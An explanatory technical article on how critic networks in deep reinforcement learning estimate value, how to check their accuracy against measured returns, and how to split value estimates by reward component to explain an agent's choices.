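# Interpreting value functions and critic networks in deep reinforcement learning

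## What a value estimate is and what its single number combines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Many agents have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses what to do. The critic takes the current situation as input and outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses that number to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. In deep reinforcement learning, both parts are neural networks. Nobody writes the rule that the critic uses to compute its estimate, so finding out what the estimate depends on requires studying the network's behaviour and internal workings.

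A value estimate usually combines several things in one number. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each episode, the agent earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and it gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls. An estimate of 2 from this critic could mean two achievements soon, four much later, or three with a lot of injury on the way.

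### States, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$, always a single number, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. (Sutton and Barto write this reward as $R_{t+1}$; both conventions are common.) The dynamics $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$.

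This description is complete only if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Real agents often observe less than that. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it a simplifying assumption that an observation reveals the whole state. The Crafter agent does not meet this assumption, because it sees only part of its map and has no memory. At best, such an agent's critic can average over all the situations that produce the same observation.

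The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards keep. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and at 0.99 it keeps about 90%. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes a discount below 1 as roughly equivalent to ignoring effects that arrive much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second. The robots in that paper had to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards, and $\gamma$ was introduced only to make training less noisy. A critic trained this way estimates a discounted sum, even though the task's objective is undiscounted.

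Discounting can determine the sign of a value. Suppose the Crafter agent loses a unit of health now and regains it 20 steps later. The two rewards, −0.1 and +0.1, cancel without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which Naderi and colleagues use in their version of this calculation, they sum to about −0.018.

Two value functions follow from the return. The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state when the agent follows policy $\pi$:

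$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, so its formula is the same with the first action fixed at $a$.

The advantage is the difference between an action's value and the state's value, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's action choices, the advantages in a state average to zero under the policy. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

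The superscript $\pi$ means that the value depends on the policy being followed. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a hole of golf in which every stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes still needed. On the same course with the same scoring, the tee has a value of −6 for a player who only putts and −3 for one who picks the best club each time and needs two drives and a putt. The critic in an actor-critic agent estimates the value under the current actor's policy, including its flaws, and not the value under the best possible play.

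### The Bellman equation

A value is an average over every future that could follow from a state. Murphy writes the probability of one such future as a long product, in which the policy's probability for each action alternates with the environment's probability for each outcome. Nobody can add up all these futures one by one in a task of any size. The Bellman equation gets round this by looking only one step ahead:

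$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

A state's value is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Sutton and Barto calculate these values on a grid of 25 squares with $\gamma = 0.9$, for an agent that moves in a random direction at each step and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a square near the edge with a value of about −1.3, so the special square is worth only $10 + 0.9 \times (-1.3) \approx 8.8$. Another special square gives a reward of 5 but is worth 5.3, because it moves the agent to a square with a positive value.

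There is one equation of this kind for each state, and all of them are linear, so they fit into a single matrix equation. Let $r_\pi$ be the list of expected next rewards, one entry per state, and let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, both averaged over the policy's choice of action. Then $V = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi r_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 r_\pi + \dots$$

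where $I$ is the identity matrix. For $\gamma$ below 1 the inverse always exists. The series on the right adds up the reward expected now, the reward expected one step later, and so on.

In this compact form, the reward function appears only in $r_\pi$. The dynamics appear in $P_\pi$, and also in $r_\pi$ if the reward depends on the next state. The policy appears in both because both average over the actions it selects. The discount multiplies $P_\pi$ and controls how fast the later terms shrink. Together, these four determine exactly one correct value for each state, but different choices of the four can produce the same values.

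### How a critic learns its number

Crafter has far too many states for a table, so a neural network $V_\phi$ with weights $\phi$ replaces the table. During training, the algorithm computes a value target for each state the agent visits and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and that target. Implementations use different targets.

The simplest choice is the return the agent actually collected after the state, the Monte Carlo target. It is right on average, but a single return depends on every lucky or unlucky event up to the end of the episode, so the targets are noisy. The alternative is to wait for one reward and let the critic's own estimate stand in for the rest. The target is then $r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$, and researchers call this bootstrapping. The gap between this target and the present estimate is the temporal-difference error,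 or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Bootstrapped targets are much less noisy, but any error in the estimate for the next state becomes part of the target for the current state.

A three-state chain illustrates the trade-off. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 12.35, after which the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state's value is $0.81 \times 12.35$, or 10.00. Suppose a half-trained critic estimates the three states' values as 8, 11 and 12. The TD errors are $0.9 \times 11 - 8 = 1.9$, $0.9 \times 12 - 11 = -0.2$ and $12.35 - 12 = 0.35$. The one-step target for the first state is $8 + 1.9 = 9.9$, which is a little low because the critic slightly underestimates the second state's value. The Monte Carlo target is 10.00.

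Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed in 2015, slides between these two extremes. It starts from estimates of the advantage that use one real reward before falling back on the critic, then two, then three, and takes a weighted average in which each further step counts $\lambda$ times as much as the one before. The average simplifies to a discounted sum of TD errors:

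$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is the single TD error, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the actual return minus the critic's estimate. In the chain, the estimated advantage of the first move is 1.90 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.98 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 2.00 at $\lambda = 1$. The chain is deterministic, so these figures don't include the noise that makes $\lambda = 1$ unattractive. On a cart-pole balancing task, Schulman and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99 and $\gamma$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They observe that $\lambda$ below 1 does harm only where the critic is inaccurate, whereas $\gamma$ below 1 distorts the objective even with a perfect critic.

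These advantage estimates are what the actor learns from. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind many of the critics that researchers have tried to interpret, each round of training begins with several copies of the agent running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm computes an advantage estimate for every action in the record. It then makes several passes over the data and nudges the policy towards actions with positive estimates and away from those with negative ones. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who introduced the method, keep the nudges small by maximising

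$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the round, making it more likely still brings no further gain.

The critic never picks an action in PPO, but it shapes the policy during training in two ways. First, the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate for the present state from the return, as a baseline. An error in this baseline adds noise to the policy update but does not bias it, provided that the baseline depends only on the state. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and the contribution of a baseline that multiplies them all equally averages to zero. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest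 Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a PPO agent to control a vibrating beam, includes the short proof. Second, the critic's estimates for later states stand in for rewards not yet observed, and errors in these estimates do bias the update. PPO usually stops each record well before the end of an episode, so the update still depends partly on these estimates even at $\lambda = 1$.

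PPO critics can learn from different targets. The beam-control agent fits its critic to empirical returns. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the estimated advantage plus the critic's current value estimate, which in the chain above would give 9.98 at $\lambda = 0.95$. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) uses the one-step target. All three targets lead to the same $V^\pi$ given unlimited data from a fixed policy and a network flexible enough to fit any values. Real training runs meet none of these conditions, so researchers should measure how far a trained critic is from the true value before interpreting it.

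The actor and critic can be separate networks or share most of one network. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks in their 2017 robot-control experiments, as does the beam-control agent, which has two hidden layers of 64 units in each network. In the shared design, the early layers feed two output layers, a policy head and a value head. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes this design as common when the input is an image. What the network learns for one task can help with the other, but the two objectives may also require conflicting changes to the shared layers. Training adds the two losses together, with a coefficient that sets how much the value error counts. The choice of design matters considerably for interpretation, because a separate critic's hidden layers are trained only to predict value, while a shared network may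 contain features that are useful to the policy but hardly used by the value head.

### Five states worth 10

Suppose a perfect critic returns 10 for each of five states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From state A, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other four states lead to a reward, after which the episode ends.

| State | What follows | Possible returns at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
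|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at every step, for ever | always 10 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 15 for treasure and −5 for damage, both at once | always 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 20 or 0 at once, by a fair coin toss, whatever the agent does | 20 or 0 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 12.35, two steps later | always 10 | 10 | 12.1 |
| E | 20 at once for one action, 0 for the other; the policy picks each half the time | 20 or 0 | 10 | 10 |

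State A is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, and D is the three-state chain again. An agent in B is about to get hurt, one in C faces a gamble that it cannot influence, and one in E gets only half the return it could. The critic outputs 10 for all five states, so the reason for the value cannot be recovered from the number alone. Further training would not make the output more informative, because 10 is already correct.

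Different combinations of rewards, transitions and discount can produce the same values, even across every state in an environment. If $V$ is the full list of values, then for any transition table $P$ and any discount $\gamma$ below 1, the reward list $r = (I - \gamma P)V$ reproduces $V$ exactly. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a state with value 10 that always leads back to itself must have a reward of 1 per step. If it leads instead to a state with value 20, its reward must be −8. Someone who knows the transitions and the discount can use this equation to recover the expected reward in each state, but only as a total over kinds of reward and an average over actions.

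The level of a value also depends partly on how the reward is defined. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a task that never ends raises every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$ without changing the ranking of actions. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues discusses a more drastic change, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. This lowers every state's value by $\Phi(s)$ and leaves every advantage unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the value function itself, the new values are zero everywhere, so a correct critic could output 0 in every state even when the choice of action matters a great deal.

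Telling the five states apart requires information that the sum discards. The expected reward at each delay separates A and D from each other and from B, C and E, which give all their reward at once. Recomputing the values under the same policy with a different discount is a cruder way to detect these differences in timing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of A rises to 100 and that of D to 12.1, while B, C and E stay at 10. The spread of returns separates B, which always yields 10, from C and E, which yield 20 or 0. Neither timing nor spread reveals the damage in B, because both are the same as for a state that gives a harmless 10 at once. Revealing the −5 requires labels that show how much of the reward comes from treasure and how much from damage.

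The remaining cases, C and E, give their rewards at the same time and have identical return distributions, 20 or 0 with equal probability. If both rewards are treasure, labels don't distinguish them either. The uncertainty comes from the environment in C and from the agent's own policy in E, and seeing this difference requires action values. In C every action is worth 10 and has an advantage of zero, while in E one action is worth 20 and the other 0, with advantages of +10 and −10. Under a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, E is worth 20 and C is still worth 10. A PPO critic outputs only state values, so anyone using one would have to get the action values another way, for instance by forcing each action in turn from the same state, following the policy from there and averaging the returns.

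## Checking what a critic estimates before interpreting it

The example of five states worth 10 assumed a perfect critic. A trained critic may output 10 for a state whose true value is 6, and an explanation of why that state is worth 10 would then explain something false. Before interpreting a critic, a researcher should work out what quantity its output estimates, compare the output with measured returns and with much simpler predictors, and test whether the critic ranks neighbouring states correctly.

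### What the output should equal

A critic's accuracy can only be judged against a particular definition of return, and most of that definition is set in the training configuration. The discount factor changes the correct value, whereas $\lambda$ leaves it unchanged but determines how much of the training target comes from the critic's own estimates. This affects how strongly a low training loss indicates that the critic is accurate.

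Rewards are often processed before they reach the critic. Atari agents typically train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a 10-point hit and a 200-point hit both count as 1. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) applies the same clipping to the returns it compares with its agents' estimates. Against unclipped returns, almost any estimate would look far too low. In the robot-control experiments in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), the PPO agents used normalized rewards clipped at ±10, while the agents trained with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, used raw rewards, so the two critics' outputs on the same task are in different units. Some implementations also train the network to output a standardized value. If the stored mean is 40 and the stored standard deviation is 5, an output of 2 means a value of 50.

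The policy used to measure returns matters just as much. Researchers often evaluate a trained agent by always taking its most probable action. In a state like E above, this could give a return of 20 and make a correct estimate of 10 look badly wrong. Checking a PPO critic requires rollouts that sample actions as in training. Nagarajan and colleagues study Q-functions that estimate the return of the greedy policy, so they measure returns with an agent that acts at random on only one step in a thousand.

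### Comparing estimates with measured returns

The most direct test needs a simulator that can save and restore its state. The researcher samples states from many episodes, restores each one, runs the policy from there $K$ times with fresh random numbers, and averages the discounted returns. If the returns from a state have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of that average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

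If the returns from a state have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.3. If that average is 10, a critic output of 10.4 is no evidence of an error, while an output of 12 is strong evidence. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 900 rollouts per state. Rollout noise also inflates the measured error averaged over many states. If the mean squared gap between the critic and the 100-rollout averages is 0.25, about $0.3^2 = 0.09$ of that is noise, and the critic's own mean squared error is about 0.16.

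Checks on agents with a partial view, like the Crafter agent, must account for what the agent can't see as well. Restoring a state also restores the hidden parts of the map, so the critic's estimate can be right on average over all the maps it can't tell apart and still be wrong for each of them.

Without a simulator that can restore states, recorded episodes still supply one return for each visited state. The usual summary is explained variance:

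$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

where the variances run over all the states in the sample. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant. Negative scores are possible and mean that it does worse. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that at $\lambda = 1$ the difference $G - V_\phi$ is the advantage estimate itself, so explained variance directly measures how much of the noise in the advantages the critic removes.

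Adding 50 to every estimate doesn't change the score, so the average error needs to be reported separately. Even a perfect critic will usually score below 1, because individual returns are partly random. Suppose true values vary across states with a variance of 16, and returns vary around each true value with a variance of 9, the same spread of 3 as before. The best possible score is then $16/25$, or 0.64. If the "returns" in the formula are bootstrapped targets, as they can be in training logs, the score partly measures how well the critic agrees with its own estimates.

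Explained variance can also change a lot during a training run. In the PPO runs of *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026), it typically rose, fell for a while, and rose again. The paper links the fall to a change in the agent's behaviour that altered which states it visited. Researchers therefore have to measure explained variance at the same checkpoint they plan to interpret. A high score also doesn't mean that the policy is good. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one variant of PPO had explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after its reward had collapsed.

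Ilyas and colleagues showed how much the training target and the true value can differ. They trained PPO and TRPO agents on simulated walking and hopping tasks, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and tested the value networks on state-action pairs held out from training. The networks predicted their own training targets with small relative error but were off by about 50% when compared with the actual returns. The error against returns was also small on the pairs used for training, so much of the problem was a failure to generalize to new states.

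The same study tested how much these critics help as baselines by computing the policy gradient repeatedly from separate samples and checking how well the results agreed. It compared the value network, no baseline, and a near-true value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. The near-true function made the gradients much more consistent. At the usual sample size of about 2,000 pairs per update, the value network was only slightly better than no baseline. Yet agents trained with no baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward. These results are from 2018 and cover only a handful of tasks, so the 50% figure is better treated as a reason to measure other critics than as an estimate for them.

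### Why a low Bellman error is not enough

TD errors are cheap to compute from recorded data, and it is tempting to treat small ones as proof of accuracy. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why this doesn't work. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the value error, the critic's estimate minus the true value. The Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, is then

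$$\epsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s')]$$

Fujimoto and colleagues use action values, but the relation has the same form. Value errors in the same direction partly cancel in the Bellman error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 100 too high in every state has a Bellman error of $100 - 99 = 1$. A critic that is off by 1 in a random direction in each state also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. At this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average absolute error in value anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

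When steps are missing from the data, a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded step and still estimate the wrong values. Take two states in a world with no rewards, so that both true values are 0, and suppose the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that outputs 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfies the equation on that step, because $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$.

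Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in standard robot-control tasks when they compared two ways of learning the value of a fixed expert policy. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to close the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target side fixed while it adjusts the other, then updates the target. In their results on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, the value error is a fraction of the average true value, and the noisy data comes from an agent that acted at random half the time.

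| Method and data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization, expert's own data | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, expert's own data | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Residual minimization, noisy data | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, noisy data | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The method with the lower Bellman error had the higher value error on both datasets, and the least accurate estimates had the lowest Bellman error in the table. But among value functions trained by the same method, the two errors correlated strongly when the data came from the policy being evaluated. A falling Bellman error can therefore still indicate progress within one method, but it can't be used to rank critics trained in different ways.

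Large TD errors don't prove that a critic is inaccurate either. In state C, where a coin toss yields either 20 or 0, a perfect critic outputs 10 and has a TD error of +10 or −10 every time. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this complication by using deterministic tasks and a deterministic policy.

### Overestimation

Some training methods push estimates predictably upward. Q-learning trains an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so the maximum averages 10.5. Bootstrapping then passes the extra 0.5, slightly discounted, back to earlier states.

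The bias typically grows with the number of actions. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that if all $m$ actions have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of an Atari controller. They also compared the estimates of DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, with the discounted returns its agents obtained in six Atari games. The estimates were consistently too high, by a huge margin in some games, and in two of the extreme cases the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. This brought the estimates much closer to the real returns.

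Double DQN only partly corrected the overestimation. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran it on 57 Atari games, it still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. Training two Q-functions, each evaluating the actions selected by the other, reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games. Putting the two functions in entirely separate networks often produced underestimates instead.

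A PPO critic's target has no maximum, so this bias doesn't arise there. It can arise in control agents whose actors or planners choose actions with high estimated values. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) measured the value error of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, and found that overestimation was acceptable in low-dimensional tasks but very large in complex locomotion tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) repeated the measurement on one such task, Dog Run, and found a smaller gap. The critic overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end, so the sign of the error can depend on the checkpoint.

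Critics can also be accurate. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) used control problems with known optimal value functions, and compared these with the critic and with Monte Carlo rollouts of the actor. The critic and the rollouts matched well overall. The gap between the critic and the rollouts measures the critic's error, while the gap between the rollouts and the optimal value measures how far the actor falls short of optimal.

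### Elapsed time and other trivial predictors

Explained variance compares a critic with a constant prediction, which is a very weak baseline. In many tasks the return depends heavily on how much of the episode remains, so a critic can score well by tracking that alone.

If an agent earns about 1 per step in undiscounted episodes of exactly 100 steps, its remaining return falls from about 100 at the start to about 1 at the last step. This decline alone has a variance of 833. If everything else, such as nearby enemies or the agent's health, adds a variance of 25, a predictor that uses only the time step has an explained variance of $833/858$, or 0.97. A critic with the same score may have learned nothing about enemies or health.

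The remedy is to compute the average return at each time step, $b(t)$, from separate episodes, and use it in place of the constant:

$$\mathrm{EV}_{\text{time}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G - b(t))}$$

If the critic's ordinary explained variance is 0.98, its error has a variance of about 17, compared with 25 for the clock. The new score is 0.31, so the critic explains less than a third of the variance that the clock leaves unexplained.

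A critic can infer how far an episode has progressed without a clock among its inputs, because the score display, the pieces left on a board or the contents of an inventory can all reveal it. In Crafter, each achievement gives a reward only once, so the number already completed is another predictor to try. In games with many levels, the average return on each level is also worth trying, since critics can rely on level-specific features. Elapsed time predicts value less well when episodes are much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, because discounting then leaves most values almost unaffected by the end of the episode.

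### Ranking nearby states

Advantages depend on small differences in value between neighbouring states. If two actions earn the same immediate reward and deterministically lead to different states, their advantages differ by $\gamma$ times the difference between those states' values. Suppose the values in a game range from 0 to 100, and two actions lead to states worth 10.0 and 10.5. A critic with typical errors of 1 can have an explained variance above 0.99 across the whole game and still rank these two states correctly only slightly more often than chance.

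Inaccurate estimates can also rank actions correctly. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that if the estimates are all too high by the same amount, the order of the actions doesn't change.

Testing the order takes many rollouts. With a return spread of 3, the difference between two averages of 100 rollouts has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.42, nearly as large as the difference of 0.5 itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 takes about 290 rollouts from each state. A reasonable procedure is to keep only the pairs whose measured difference exceeds two standard errors, then report how often the critic ranks the better state higher. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) uses a pairwise score of this kind for language-model critics. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) tests advantages more directly in robot-control tasks by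 comparing the estimates with advantages computed from 1,000-step rollouts, though it calls the results rough diagnostics.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that a critic's estimates can lose the differences in value between nearby states. They trained PPO agents on FrozenLake, a grid maze with slippery ice and holes, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The true value of a square is therefore the probability of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's estimates became less accurate and differed less between neighbouring squares. They found a similar flattening in language models, where critics got better at telling successful responses from failed ones while their estimates varied less within each response.

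### What a failed check means

An inaccurate critic can still help an agent learn, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, but it can also do harm. *EVPO* (2026) trained PPO on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found that a poor critic coincided with noisy policy updates and a low, unstable success rate. To test whether the critic was the cause, the experimenters added random noise to the outputs of a converged critic.

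A critic that fails these checks is still worth interpreting because it shaped the policy. For example, its estimate might jump whenever a key comes into view, even though rollouts show that keys make no difference to the return. With bootstrapped advantages, PPO would have credited the actions that brought keys into view, which may explain why the agent looks for them. The jump would not mean that keys lead to reward in this game, or that the agent will earn more after seeing one.

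A critic that fails a check may still support some interpretations, depending on how it fails. If its estimates are all off by the same amount, their absolute values can't be used as forecasts, but the differences between states are still usable. A critic that can't order neighbouring states may still separate safe situations from hopeless ones. If the errors occur only in rarely visited states, we can limit claims about what will happen to the states where the estimates match the rollouts.

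## Splitting a value by type and time of reward

Programmers often write a reward function as a sum of terms. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which an agent lands a spacecraft, the terms include a bonus for landing safely, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and smaller rewards for staying upright and approaching the pad slowly. The training code normally passes only the sum to the critic. If the code keeps the terms separate, the critic can output a value for each one. A critic can also have separate outputs for rewards at different delays.

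### Why component values add up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $m$ components, $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t+k}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q_i^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of component $i$ alone. State values and advantages split in the same way. Each component can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the last step is a sum. A reward that multiplies speed by safety doesn't split like this.

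The derivation uses a single policy throughout. Each $Q_i^\pi$ is the amount of component $i$ that the whole agent will collect while it pursues the total reward. The Bellman equation for one component is therefore

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i^\pi(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

with the same next action $a'$ for every component.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) turn this into a method for actor-critic algorithms. The Q-network gets one output per component, each output learns from its own part of the reward, and the algorithm adds up the outputs when it improves the policy. They applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. SAC gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, and this bonus has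 to be a component too, or the components won't add up to the critic's total.

The basic method performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC across eight control tasks. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation, and applying this rule to each component separately caused part of the problem. Suppose one network estimates 12 for treasure and −4 for damage, a total of 8, and the other estimates 9 and 0, a total of 9. Taking the lower estimate for each component gives 9 and −4, a total of 5, which is lower than either network's total. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took every component from the network with the lower total. They also added an existing method for handling conflicts between the components' gradients. With both changes, the split agent slightly outperformed SAC on average, though its scores varied more.

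Because the weights stay outside the component values, a researcher can change the weights and recompute the total without retraining. The result is the value of the current policy under a different reward. It doesn't predict how the agent would behave after training on that reward.

Someone with a finished PPO agent can still obtain component values by freezing the policy, recording each reward term separately over many episodes, and training a new critic with one output per term. The new critic estimates the rewards that the policy will collect, and its total may differ from the original critic's output. If the original critic outputs 10 for a state and the new components sum to 8, the split doesn't show which component accounts for the other 2.

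### When each component assumes its own best action

A common mistake is to train each component with ordinary Q-learning, so that its target uses the next action that is best for that component alone. Suppose an agent is one step from a fork where going left yields 10 of treasure, going right yields 8 of gold, and either choice ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values before the fork are 9 for treasure and 0 for gold, because the agent will go left. If the components are trained independently, the treasure target uses the left turn and the gold target uses the right turn. Their values are then 9 and 7.2, which sum to 16.2, although the discounted return from that point can be at most 9.

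The Hybrid Reward Architecture, which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017 to speed up learning, trains its components in this way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues tested it on Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. In the square directly below the best treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode timed out. Taking the treasure ends the episode, but the component values showed that the estimate for moving right included both the treasure and some gold that the agent could still fetch. That gold was still available after each bump into the wall, so the agent never moved up to the treasure.

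Russell and Zimdars had avoided this inconsistency in 2003. In their method, as Juozapaitis and colleagues describe it, every component's target uses the next action the agent takes. This is a decomposed version of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of the policy it follows during training. The components converge to the correct values for a policy that sometimes explores by acting at random. If the agent stops exploring after training, its component values still include the effect of random mistakes it no longer makes.

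Juozapaitis and colleagues removed this problem by choosing the next action that maximises the summed value and using that action in every component's target. They proved that when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

| Method | Next action in each component's target | Policy that the component values describe |
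|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | best for that component alone | a different one for each component |
| Decomposed SARSA | the one the agent takes while exploring | the exploring policy |
| Decomposed Q-learning | best for the sum of the components | the greedy policy |

Cliffworld is small enough that the true component values can be calculated. In experiments, neural-network versions of decomposed SARSA and decomposed Q-learning learned values very close to the true ones, while the Hybrid Reward Architecture's values stayed far from them. Readers should check which next action the training code used before interpreting a published split.

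### Explaining a choice between two actions

Component values are most useful for comparing actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation for choosing $a_1$ over $a_2$ as the list of differences

$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

with any weights already included in the components. The differences add up to the total advantage of $a_1$ over $a_2$. Suppose an agent can reach a treasure room through a tunnel or over a bridge:

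| Component | Tunnel | Bridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Coins | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Damage | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | +3 |

Such a list becomes hard to read with a dozen components. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds $d$, the total size of the differences that count against the chosen action. Here $d = 4 + 1 = 5$, so treasure alone is enough, with a difference of 6.

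A second set shows why all of those positive reasons are needed. It is the smallest group of negative differences whose combined size exceeds $v$, the sum of the selected positive differences excluding the smallest. Larger negative differences are preferred. Here $v = 6 - 6 = 0$, so damage alone is enough. The explanation is that the tunnel offers more treasure, which outweighs the extra damage.

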